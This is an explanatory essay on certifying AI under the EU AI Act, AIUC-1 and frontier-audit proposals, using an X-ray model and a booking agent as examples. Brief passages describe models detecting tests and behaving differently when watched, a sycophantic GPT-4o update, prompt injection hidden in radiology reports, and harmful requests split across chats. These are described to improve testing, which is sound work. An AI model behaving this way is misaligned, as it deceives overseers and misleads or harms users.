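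Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by following harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, manufacturers can still do this when the product contains high-risk AI, as long as the standards also cover the AI Act's requirements. The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which already covered cars and aircraft. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, because the EU writes the corresponding requirements into those products' own laws.

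### The path of the X-ray software

Medical devices stayed in Section A, so the path of the X-ray software is as follows:

1. The software is a medical device, because its maker intends it to help doctors diagnose and treat patients.
2. The EU's medical device regulation puts software that informs such decisions in class IIa or higher. Class III is for decisions that could lead to death or irreversible harm.
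3. Class IIa and every class above it require a notified body, so the software is high-risk under the AI Act.
4. The maker follows the procedure in the medical device regulation, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it.

The maker might argue against class III because a radiologist still reads every image, but it would also need a notified body in class IIa.

Annex III lists systems for the triage of emergency patients, which might include software that moves cases of collapsed lung to the top of a list. If only Annex III applied, the maker could assess its own software. But the Omnibus requires a system covered by both Annex III and product legislation to follow the product's procedure.

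Article 43 adds parts of Annex VII to that procedure. In the original Act, those parts covered the examination of documents, data and tests. Jacobs and colleagues objected that, under some product laws, an assessor could approve a product with high-risk AI without examining the provider's quality management system. The Commission's first proposal for the Omnibus would have added that examination but removed the rules on data and tests. Under product laws that rely on quality assurance alone, nobody would have had to assess the AI itself. The final text adds the examination of the quality management system and keeps the rules on data and tests.

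The additional work may be modest for a medical device maker, which already has to run a quality management system and can build the AI Act's requirements into it. The Commission must also specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws already give equal or better protection. The AI Act's requirements may then apply only in part to the products those laws cover.

### Annex VI and Annex VII

Under internal control, the provider carries out three checks, according to Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. It also verifies that the AI system's development and plans for monitoring it after sale match the documentation. No outsider has to read the documents before the first sale, though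 an authority may ask to see them later.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires a notified body, rather than the provider, to carry out the conformity assessment. The X-ray company would follow most of this procedure. It would submit a list of its AI systems, the technical documentation for each and a description of its quality management system. It would also declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which prevents it from applying to two at once and keeping the more favourable decision. The notified body would then decide whether the quality management system complies with Article 17, much as an auditor checks a management system against ISO/IEC 42001.

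The notified body also examines the technical documentation for version 3.2. Where relevant and necessary, the company must give it full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate. An assessor with that access could check for leakage between the training and test images, which may not be apparent from the test report.

If the documents leave doubts, the notified body may require further evidence or tests. Suppose the company has set a limit of 5 per cent on the share of collapsed lungs its model misses, and reports three misses in 100 cases. A model with a true miss rate of 5 per cent would have three or fewer misses about 26 per cent of the time, so the result is not convincing evidence that the model meets the limit. The notified body could ask for a fresh test on 336 collapsed lungs with at most ten misses. If the company's tests still do not satisfy it,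 the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".

The notified body can request access to the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means, and it has to give reasons for the request. Running the finished software on new X-rays presumably does not require this access, so the restriction is a bigger obstacle to checking a mathematical proof about the network than to measuring its miss rate.

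If the training data do not meet the requirements, the company has to retrain the model before applying again. After approval, the notified body carries out periodic audits, during which it may retest the AI. Annex VII does not require unannounced visits. The lack of such visits helped PIP hide its industrial silicone. The medical device regulation does require them, so the X-ray company should expect one, but a provider of face recognition might never receive one.

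The three routes to certification all have a counterpart in the two annexes:

| Route | Annex VI | Annex VII |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying the management system | The provider checks its own quality management system | The notified body assesses the system and then audits it periodically |
| Certifying the AI system against criteria | The provider examines its own technical documentation | The notified body examines the documentation, with access to data where relevant |
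| Testing the component | The provider relies on its own tests | The notified body reviews the provider's tests, may require more, and does its own if dissatisfied |

Annex VII requires a notified body to examine the management system and the documentation, but to test the AI system itself only if it doubts the company's tests. If it finds the company's test report convincing, it can approve version 3.2 without running it on any X-rays. Its staff therefore need to be able to recognise a weak test, which is one reason to treat the work as product certification. Jacobs and colleagues report that the European association of accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, for notified bodies that use Annex VII, because the procedure involves more than auditing a management system.

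Whichever annex applied, buyers will see the CE marking, by which a provider indicates that its product meets EU requirements. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. If face-recognition software had no such number, a buyer could infer that the provider had assessed it without a notified body.

### Harmonised standards and ISO/IEC 42001

Requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy and "relevant" data are hard to design for, so EU product law usually relies on standards to supply the detail. The Commission first asks the European standards organisations to draft a harmonised standard. It told the European Ombudsman that it reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat them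 as complying with the corresponding law.

The European Commission's request for AI standards limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements covered by the standard, or by the part of it that a company follows. For example, following a standard on logs would not create a presumption that the X-ray model is accurate. Companies may also ignore the standards and demonstrate compliance in another way, although a biometric provider that does so needs a notified body.

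ISO/IEC 42001 does not give this presumption, because the Commission has not published a reference to it as a harmonised standard under the Act. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Commission's AI Office noted in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final Act. The standard lets a company decide which risks to accept, whereas Article 17 requires a system that ensures compliance with the law, so the company cannot accept a risk that the law forbids. The records a company keeps under ISO/IEC 42001 of risk assessments, staff training and corrections are still useful, since a notified body will want to see many of the same things.

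The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard to support the Act. It contains requirements and guidance for AI providers' quality management systems in any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

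The X-ray company can now use EN 18286 to show that its quality management system complies with Article 17. This creates no presumption that its images are suitable for training or that its model is accurate enough. Other standards in the same programme cover those questions. Longterm Wiki reports that in October 2025 the standards organisations agreed on exceptional measures to finish the programme by the end of 2026, including publishing some drafts directly after a successful public enquiry. This leaves little time for another delay, because the Commission still has to review each standard before the presumption can apply.

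Another draft, prEN 18285, covers the assessment itself. The German engineering association VDE expects it to set out phases and checkpoints, the types of evidence for each requirement, and the roles of provider and assessor. This could prevent one notified body from accepting a test report that another would reject.

The gaps in the programme matter most to biometric providers. EN 18286 does not cover the requirements for data, human oversight or accuracy, so a provider that follows only this standard cannot choose internal control. It will need a notified body until harmonised standards or common specifications cover the rest.

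### Designating notified bodies

An organization that wants to become a notified body applies to an authority in its member state, which assesses its competence and independence and then notifies the Commission and the other member states. The Omnibus added a list of codes that define what each body may assess. Some codes refer to a product law or a type of biometric system, and others to a technology. To assess the X-ray software, a body would need the code for medical devices and probably also the one for machine learning that processes images and video.

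Member states have probably designated few notified bodies under the Act, though the number is unclear. The codes became law only in July 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) mentions delays in setting up national authorities and assessment frameworks.

Accreditation is the usual step towards becoming a notified body under the AI Act, but only a member state can designate one. Announcements by certifiers can obscure this distinction. DEKRA, a German testing company, calls itself the first laboratory accredited under the Act in *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI*, after the Dutch accreditation body approved it for biometric systems. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* goes further and describes DEKRA as officially authorised to carry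 out assessments under the Act. A provider should check the EU's list of notified bodies before signing a contract.

The Omnibus allows bodies that already assess medical devices to assess the AI in those devices for 18 months, if the authorities have checked the bodies against some of the AI Act's rules on independence and competence. The bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. They can combine this with an application under the product law if that law provides for it.

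For a few systems, the Commission will appoint the assessor. If the developer of a general-purpose AI model builds its own face-recognition system on that model and needs a third-party assessment, it will usually apply to the AI Office. The Commission then assigns the assessment to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The developer still pays the notified body directly but cannot choose a lenient one.

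### The postponed dates

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for products. The EU postponed both dates because, according to the recitals of the Omnibus, delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities would have made compliance much more expensive.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | The requirements begin to apply to the uses in Annex III, including biometric systems |
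| 2 August 2028 | The requirements begin to apply to high-risk AI in the products covered by Annex I |

If the X-ray software were only a medical device, the Act's high-risk requirements would apply to it from 2 August 2028. If it also counts as emergency triage under Annex III, the date is less clear, because the Omnibus specifies which procedure applies to such a system but doesn't expressly specify the date. A cautious company would prepare for December 2027.

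Even after these dates, the hospital could buy software that nobody has assessed under the AI Act. If the maker lawfully sold at least one copy of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which could matter to a public hospital. Until then, the hospital should ask the maker which of the Act's requirements the notified body examined.

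### Requirements without numbers

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms argued for random testing in 2023 with the draft AI Act in mind. They feared that the draft would create an illusion of trust, because a provider could pass a conformity assessment without statistically valid evidence that its system works.

The final Act does require tests. Under Article 9, the provider must test a high-risk system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. Neither article sets a numerical threshold or requires testing on a random sample from a described population, and the Omnibus did not change either article. The X-ray company could set its limit on missed collapsed lungs at 5 or 20 per cent, and the text of the Act alone would not show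 which was acceptable.

The usual defence of keeping thresholds out of the Act is that one law has to cover exam marking, face recognition and chest X-rays. No single error rate could suit them all, and a figure that was strict in 2024 might be far too lax by 2028. Standards are easier to revise than legislation, and a risk analysis can consider what happens when a particular system fails. This is a good argument, but it depends on somebody setting the thresholds elsewhere.

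General standards might not set a minimum level of accuracy. EN 18286 applies to every sector, and an equally broad standard on accuracy would face the same difficulty as the law. It could still prescribe a method, such as the random test that Nessler and his co-authors call for, and require the provider to use it to show that the system reaches the level stated in its instructions. A standard for one type of product could set the minimum level. The Omnibus creates an opportunity for this by obliging the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and their product laws together. A standard for medical imaging could include a minimum detection rate for collapsed lungs.

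In the meantime, the thresholds depend on each provider's risk analysis. This is tolerable for the X-ray software, because a notified body can reject a 20 per cent miss rate as inappropriate and ask for a larger test. It is a much more serious problem for software that ranks job applicants, because the provider chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the software has passed.

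## General-purpose models, agents and systems that change

The AI Act requires a provider to test a high-risk system against thresholds that suit its purpose. Software that ranks job applicants has a clear purpose, but a general-purpose model can draft a letter, explain a drug or write a program, and its developer cannot list everything people will use it for. The model and the software around it may also change several times before a certificate expires.

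### ChatGPT as a case study

In 2023 Levene and Wooldridge used ChatGPT as the case study for their certification proposal and investigated how far it might conform to the principles of trustworthy AI. At the time, ChatGPT was mainly a program that answered typed questions.

Such a product is hard to assess against the qualities that Adel and colleagues set out a year later. To judge reliability, an assessor has to know the task, because one bad suggestion in 20 is harmless when ChatGPT proposes newsletter titles but dangerous when it proposes drug doses. Judging fairness requires knowing whom the answers affect, and judging explainability requires knowing who will read them. An assessor can raise doubts about ChatGPT under each quality, but has to choose a use before turning those doubts into criteria.

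Since 2023 OpenAI has replaced the models behind ChatGPT but kept the name. A certificate issued in June 2023 would now describe a product that nobody can use. Companies have also built agents on general-purpose models. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes agents that browse the web, run code and make purchases, typically making hundreds of decisions before a person sees the result.

The accuracy of single answers is a poor guide to how often an agent will complete a task that takes many decisions. If an agent made 100 decisions, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, and any mistake spoiled the task, it would complete only about 37 per cent of its tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the true figure may be much higher, and a tester has to measure it on whole tasks.

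### Why there is no single population to sample

The random test of the X-ray model started from a description of its application domain. For a general-purpose model, any such description involves an arbitrary choice. Suppose a model gets 98 per cent of appointment letters right and 80 per cent of questions about drugs. It scores 96.2 per cent on a sample with nine letters for every drug question, and 89 per cent on an equal mix. Both figures are correct, but each applies only to its own mix of tasks.

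The developer could treat its actual usage as the population, drawing a random sample from last month's conversations and having people check the answers. It would learn something useful about its service, but a hospital's questions may make up a tiny part of the sample, and next month's mix will differ, especially if the developer adds a feature. A random sample would also contain very few of the rare requests that could do the most harm, such as those from someone planning a cyberattack. The statistical certificates for language models instead specify a distribution of prompts, and their results apply only to that distribution.

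### Three things a certifier can assess instead

Suppose the X-ray company launches a second product, an agent built on another company's general-purpose model. The agent reads finished radiology reports, finds those that recommend a follow-up scan, books an appointment and writes to the patient. The hospital could seek assurance about this use of the agent, about a defined capability or safeguard of the underlying model, or about the model's developer.

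| What the certifier assesses | Example of a claim | What the hospital still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| A deployed use | The agent books the wrong scan for fewer than 1 per cent of reports from the described hospitals | How the agent performs on any other task |
| A capability or safeguard | The model refused all but two of 1,000 specified requests for help with cyberattacks | Whether other requests would succeed, and whether the agent books scans correctly |
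| The developer's safety practices | The developer followed its own rules when it released the model | How the model behaves inside the agent |

Certifying a deployed use gives testers a defined application domain again. A tester can sample radiology reports, and a radiographer can say which scan each patient needed. The drawback is that a model with 1,000 uses would need 1,000 tests. This approach also gives much of the responsibility to the organisation that deploys the model, which is reasonable because that organisation knows the patients and the task. The AI Act goes further in some cases. Under Article 25, a hospital that gave a general-purpose chatbot a high-risk purpose, such as emergency triage, would take on the duties of a provider.

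Many customers can use the result of a safeguard test. Such a test is most valuable for harms that do not depend on the customer's business, such as help with making weapons. However, attackers do not choose their requests at random, so the refusal rate on a fixed list does not measure the chance that the next attack will fail. The result also depends on how hard the testers tried. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a short assessment can miss abilities that only sophisticated prompting brings out. It adds that safe components can form an unsafe system; for example, a model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still help a user who spreads the request over several.

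Their own proposal is to audit the whole company. A developer usually has many models, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An assessor who examines only the flagship model may assess it correctly and still miss the developer's riskiest system. A company-wide audit matters to governments and insurers, who worry about everything the developer does. The hospital needs it less, since even an excellent developer can supply a model that misreads "no follow-up required".

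### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

General AI management standards contain little that is specific to agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds only one such point in ISO/IEC 42001, which is that the degree of autonomy is a factor to consider. EU law requires somewhat more. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the AI Act requires providers to consider an agent's autonomy in their risk management, which in practice means deciding which actions it may take alone and which need human involvement.

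The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched a certification scheme for agents in 2025. The version of its standard, AIUC-1, that accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation* dates from July 2026 and has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. For the booking agent, they would include these:

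- The agent can see only the data that its task requires.
- Safeguards stop it from taking actions beyond its authority, such as cancelling another patient's scan.
- The company keeps logs that allow it to reconstruct what the agent did.
- The company has a plan for harmful outputs, with a named person in charge.
- Outside experts test the agent's use of tools at least every three months.

At least every three months, outsiders also have to test the agent for harmful answers, answers outside its task, invented facts and any other serious risks the company has identified. The company needs a further programme of attacks on the agent, for example with instructions hidden in a radiology report. AIUC treats some other requirements as optional, including a system that flags high-risk outputs for human review.

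An external auditor assesses the controls, and AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman, the first firm to audit under the scheme, expects the process to take most companies four to eight weeks, including time to fix gaps. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from the maker of a certified customer-service agent, states that the certificate is valid for 12 months, provided the three-monthly tests continue.

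This examines a product much more closely than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does, because somebody outside the company tries to make the agent fail. But none of the 51 requirements sets a maximum failure rate. For example, the company must have experts test for invented facts, but the requirement sets no limit on how many are acceptable. A buyer therefore needs the test results as well as the certificate.

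The buyer also needs to know what the certificate covers. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* criticises the standard for not defining "AI agent", which lets the vendor decide what counts as one and which agent, tools and data flows to submit. If the X-ray company submitted the agent without its connection to the booking system, the certificate would not cover the part that can do the most damage. Zeltser also advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate itself reflects only the annual audit.

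Testing every three months limits how long a fault can persist, but an agent can still make many errors between tests. Suppose the agent handles 200 reports a day, and a change to its instructions makes it write to the wrong patient in 1 per cent of cases. If the change comes at a random time between two tests, the agent will send about 90 letters to the wrong people, on average, before the next test. With yearly tests, the average would be about 365. A test with 100 reports would also have a 37 per cent chance of missing the fault. Complaints from patients will probably reveal it sooner than testing does.

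### Assurance levels for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for the companies that build the most capable models. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Their cost estimates are very rough, and their forecasts of readiness date from January 2026.

| Level | Length of audit | Estimated cost | What the auditors could conclude | Readiness |
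|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | They found no glaring problems in one system | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | They reproduced some of the company's own tests, and it followed its release rules | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | The company has carried out no large training run in secret | Possibly early 2027 |
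| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | The company is keeping its commitments, even if it is trying to deceive the auditors | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Level 1 auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. Level 2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but could still miss deliberate fraud. At the higher levels, auditors would also receive far more access.

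The levels measure how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at level 3 that a developer's safeguards are very poor, so readers who see "level 3" in a press release also need to know what the auditor concluded.

These audits also do not yet amount to certification in ISO's sense, which needs stated requirements. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are so far no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier developers. Auditors can check a company against the law, industry practice and its own safety policy, but two companies with different policies could receive equally favourable reports for quite different behaviour. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, though the proposed audits would at least include tests of the models.

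### A result belongs to a configuration

Suppose a general-purpose model scores 70 per cent on a reasoning test in the standard setup, and 100 per cent when its developer adapts the surrounding software to the model. The model's name is the same in both cases, but the software accounts for the 30-point difference.

Both scores are correct, the higher one for the adapted setup and the lower one for a plain setup. A certificate that named only the model could include either score, so it has to name the configuration too, and the tester should use the configuration that customers will run.

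Brundage and colleagues say an agent's configuration includes the standing instructions to the model, filters on inputs and outputs, the rules that send some requests to a different model, the databases the agent searches, its tools, its memory and the settings for individual users. They call the gradual divergence between the audited and the running system "configuration drift", and switching on one new tool can be enough to cause it.

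Testing every combination is rarely possible. If the booking agent can run on either of two models, with any subset of five tools and one of three sets of instructions, it has 2 × 2⁵ × 3 = 192 configurations. Testing each on 59 cases would take 11,328 test runs. Certifying a narrow range of configurations and disabling the rest is more practical. AIUC recommends that banks define an "operating envelope" for each system, covering its permitted tasks, data, tools, actions and limits. Outside that envelope, the bank should reconsider whether to use the system.

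Even in the right configuration, a system may behave differently in a test than in real use. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* warns that the most capable models can increasingly detect a test and adjust their behaviour. An X-ray model like the one in this example cannot do this, but an agent that reads an obviously made-up patient name might. Testers can make their cases look like ordinary work and compare the results with logs of real use. If the agent asks permission before every cancellation in the test but before only half of them on the ward, the test result should carry little weight.

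### Changes that come from elsewhere

The X-ray company decides when to update its own model but has less control over the general-purpose model inside its booking agent. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to make it more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, cites the episode as an example of how one provider's decision can affect many applications at once. It puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80 per cent.

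If a scheme that tests every three months had tested an affected agent shortly before the update, it would have recorded good results then and at the next test, and missed the bad week in between. Only continuous monitoring or a test triggered by the update could have detected it. The company could also ask its supplier for a version of the model that doesn't change. That works until the supplier retires that version, when all the customers who depend on it have to switch and retest at about the same time.

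Backups are another source of unnoticed change. Most developers of AI applications keep a second provider's model ready in case the first one fails, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. This is good engineering, but the certifier should test the booking agent on both models. Otherwise, the agent is outside its certified configuration whenever the backup takes over.

A certificate can also lose value when nothing in the system has changed. If attackers get better tools, an agent that resisted last year's attacks may not resist this year's. AIUC therefore lists new threats among the events that should trigger a reassessment, alongside changes to the model, instructions, data sources, tools, permissions, monitoring, group of users and intended use. It generally prefers to repeat only the affected tests, if the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. This is easy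 to show when the wording of patients' letters changes, but nearly impossible when the underlying model is replaced, because every part of the agent's behaviour depends on the model.

AIUC-1 leaves much of this decision to the company, which documents the changes that need formal review and tests them internally before release. The hospital should ask whether these include changes to the agent's instructions, because changing a single sentence there can alter the agent's behaviour as much as a new program would.

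### How long a certificate lasts

Certification schemes deal with change by limiting how long a certificate lasts, specifying which changes require a new assessment, or approving some changes in advance.

| Arrangement | Longest period | What happens when the system changes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits | The certificate stays valid if the company follows its procedure for changes |
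| AI Act certificate for a use in Annex III | Four years | A substantial modification requires a new assessment |
| AI Act certificate for a product under Annex I | Five years | A substantial modification requires a new assessment |
| AIUC-1 certificate | 12 months, with tests every three months | The company reviews and tests the changes on its own list |
| US authorisation of a medical device with a change plan | No fixed period | Changes within the plan need no new application |

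The three-year period for a management certificate is defensible because a company's procedures change more slowly than its products. Those procedures should also cover changes in the products. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that an annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists model drift among the sources of risk, so an auditor can ask how the company watches for it.

The AI Act's rule on substantial modifications prevents a certificate from covering whatever the provider sells under the same name for four or five years, which would be too long for an AI product. Article 3 defines substantial modifications as changes that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affect compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. After such a change, Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale,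 changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the original assessment do not count as substantial.

Annex VII requires the provider to tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether to require a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. A provider that assesses its own system decides alone whether a change is substantial, and has an incentive to conclude that it is not.

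The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes greater use of advance approval. Since a change in the law in December 2022, it can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. Under its guidance, the plan describes the intended modifications, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The company may then release an updated version without a new application if it follows the plan.

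Both systems depend on how specific the plan is. "We will retrain the model when new data become available" would allow almost any change. A useful plan for the X-ray software might let the company add images from portable machines but require it to keep the same type of network and intended use. The company could release the new model only if it missed at most ten of 336 newly sampled collapsed lungs and stayed within the limit on false alarms. The plan should also cap the number of attempts. With those details, the assessor approves a test in advance instead of an unknown result, which seems the best arrangement for a product that improves often.

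Brundage and colleagues would like each certificate to state the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of them changes, instead of expiring on a fixed date. They would combine this with yearly or half-yearly reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, reviews after each release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the running system. They admit that nobody has agreed how large a change has to be to affect a certificate. If every altered sentence in the system's instructions suspended a certificate, customers would soon ignore the suspensions.

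### Updating the X-ray software

The company is preparing version 3.3 of its X-ray software. The certificates for the software and the trained model apply only to version 3.2, so neither covers the update until the certifier has reviewed it. Much of the evidence behind them may still be valid, depending on what the company changed.

| Evidence for version 3.2 | Same model, compressed to run faster | Higher threshold | Retrained model |
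|---|---|---|---|
| Management certificate | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Proof that the list-sorting code is correct | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Random test of the model | Survives if the answers hardly change | The laboratory recalculates it | Needs a fresh sample |
| Proofs that answers on particular images are stable | Need repeating | Need repeating | Need repeating |
| Radiologists' ratings of the coloured marking | Need a brief check | Survive for images that the software still flags | Need repeating |

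The management certificate survives everything in the table because it was never about version 3.2.

A laboratory can assess a higher threshold without collecting new X-rays if it kept the model's score for every image. Suppose version 3.2 missed six of 336 collapsed lungs at a threshold of 0.3, and another nine had scores between 0.3 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5 the model would miss 15, more than the ten allowed, so the laboratory can reject the change. A recalculated pass would be valid only if the company had chosen the new threshold without looking at those scores.

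Compressing a model means storing its numbers less precisely, which saves computing time and should rarely alter an answer. The laboratory can check this without knowing which patients have a collapsed lung. It runs both versions on new X-rays from the same population and counts the images on which they disagree. Let *d* be the share of all X-rays on which they disagree, and *b* the share that show a collapsed lung. In the worst case, every disagreement is a collapsed lung that version 3.2 flagged and version 3.3 missed. Therefore

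miss rate of 3.3 ≤ miss rate of 3.2 + *d*/*b*.

If the two versions agree on all of 2,995 X-rays, the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that *d* is below 0.1 per cent. With *b* at 7.5 per cent, the miss rate can have risen by at most 1.3 percentage points. If the original test had shown a miss rate below 3 per cent, the new version's would be below 4.3 per cent, within the company's limit of 5 per cent. This conclusion holds with at least 90 per cent confidence, because either of the two tests could give a misleading result. A scheme that requires 95 per cent would need somewhat larger samples. The hospital takes about 1,000 chest X-rays a month, so three such hospitals could supply the images in a month, and no radiologist would have to label them.

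The same shortcut fails for a retrained model. If versions 3.2 and 3.3 disagreed on 2 per cent of X-rays, the miss rate could rise by as much as 27 points under the formula. Most of those disagreements may be improvements, but only labelled images can show that, so the laboratory has to draw a fresh sample and repeat the test. It can reuse the description of the application domain, the minimum requirements and the test plan, which took a long time to agree on.

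While the laboratory works, the hospital can keep using version 3.2, which runs on the hospital's own computers. It may not be able to do the same with the booking agent, because the agent's model runs on another company's computers and the old version may be gone before anyone has tested the new one.

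## Whether the certifier's word can be relied on

A fresh test of version 3.3 helps the hospital only if the laboratory runs the test properly and reports the results honestly. The hospital cannot easily check either of these, just as it could not check the software. Certification therefore makes sense only if buyers have better reasons to believe the certifier than to believe the maker.

### The market argument

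*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, which the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, makes an economic case for certification that runs roughly as follows:

1. Buyers cannot tell good AI from bad before they buy it.
2. They therefore pay no more for good AI, and makers cannot recover the cost of producing it.
3. A credible certificate shows buyers which AI is good.
4. Buyers act on the certificate.
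5. Makers then invest in quality to earn it.

The first two steps come from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot recognise a bad used car (a lemon) offer a low price for every car. Suppose half the X-ray programs on sale are good and worth €100,000 to a hospital, and half are poor and worth €40,000. A good program costs €80,000 to supply and a poor one €30,000. A hospital that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, €70,000. Makers of good programs lose money at that price, so they leave the market, and hospitals will then pay only €40,000.

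Now suppose a certifier offers a certificate for €10,000. If only good software can get it, hospitals will pay €100,000 for certified software, and the good makers can return to the market with a profit of €10,000. But a poor maker that got the certificate would gain much more, because its price would rise from €40,000 to €100,000. It would pay up to €60,000 for the certificate, while a good maker could afford at most €20,000. A high fee therefore cannot keep the poor makers out. The certifier has to find out which software is poor and refuse to certify it.

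There is some evidence that buyers and investors struggle to judge AI for themselves. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* cites a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. While 73 per cent agreed that companies with better responsible AI practices were likely to be more successful financially, only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess risks as good. Makers could help by publishing their products' weaknesses, but this would give useful material to competitors and anyone who wants to sue them, and buyers still could not verify the information.

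### Evidence, law and indifferent buyers

Certification may demand evidence that companies do not have. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* argues that leading developers already keep test results, monitoring logs and incident records, so certifiers mainly need to standardise and verify them. A basic grade could rely on this evidence, and companies could earn higher grades by showing that their AI benefits people. The argument works well for the basic grade but is less convincing for the higher ones, because the same paper says there is no mature, widely adopted way to measure benefit. The Swedish mammography trial did measure a benefit, but it needed about 106,000 women.

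Some critics would prefer legislation, which has democratic authority and can compel companies to comply. The paper treats certification as an addition to the law. Legislators set minimum requirements, standards organisations add technical detail, and certifiers verify that companies comply. In June 2026 Connecticut adopted a law that combines the two approaches by creating a pilot programme for independent organisations that assess whether AI systems meet the state's safety objectives.

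Buyers may also not care about certificates, since many choose software for its price, convenience or brand. The proposed remedy is to build certificates into purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks. SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customers' data, spread this way. Business customers began asking for an independent report, and suppliers obtained one even though no law required it.

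A purchasing rule that requires suppliers to hold a certificate before they bid creates demand for certificates, but not necessarily for accurate ones, because a supplier may well prefer the least thorough certifier.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of plants with a high potential for pollution since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, testing whether a different arrangement would produce more accurate audits.

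The existing system had several formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their approval with the regulator every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify them for inaccurate reports. Yet plants that reported a payment had spent an average of about 24,000 rupees on an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

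The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. Of these, 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The other 233, selected at random, had a new arrangement:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work at an average plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
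- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants that had chosen their own auditors, without warning those auditors that this might happen. The table compares the two groups. "Just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal maximum, and the particles are dust and soot from boiler chimneys.

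| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Rechecked particle readings just below the limit | 19 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29 per cent | about 5 per cent |

Where plants chose their auditors, only 7 per cent of the auditors' particle readings were above the limit, compared with 59 per cent of the colleges'. The auditors' readings clustered below the limit but the colleges' did not, so the plants had not simply cleaned up until they just met it.

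Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully under the new one, so it did not work merely by attracting more honest people. Average pollution at the plants under the new arrangement also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, mainly because the worst polluters cut their emissions.

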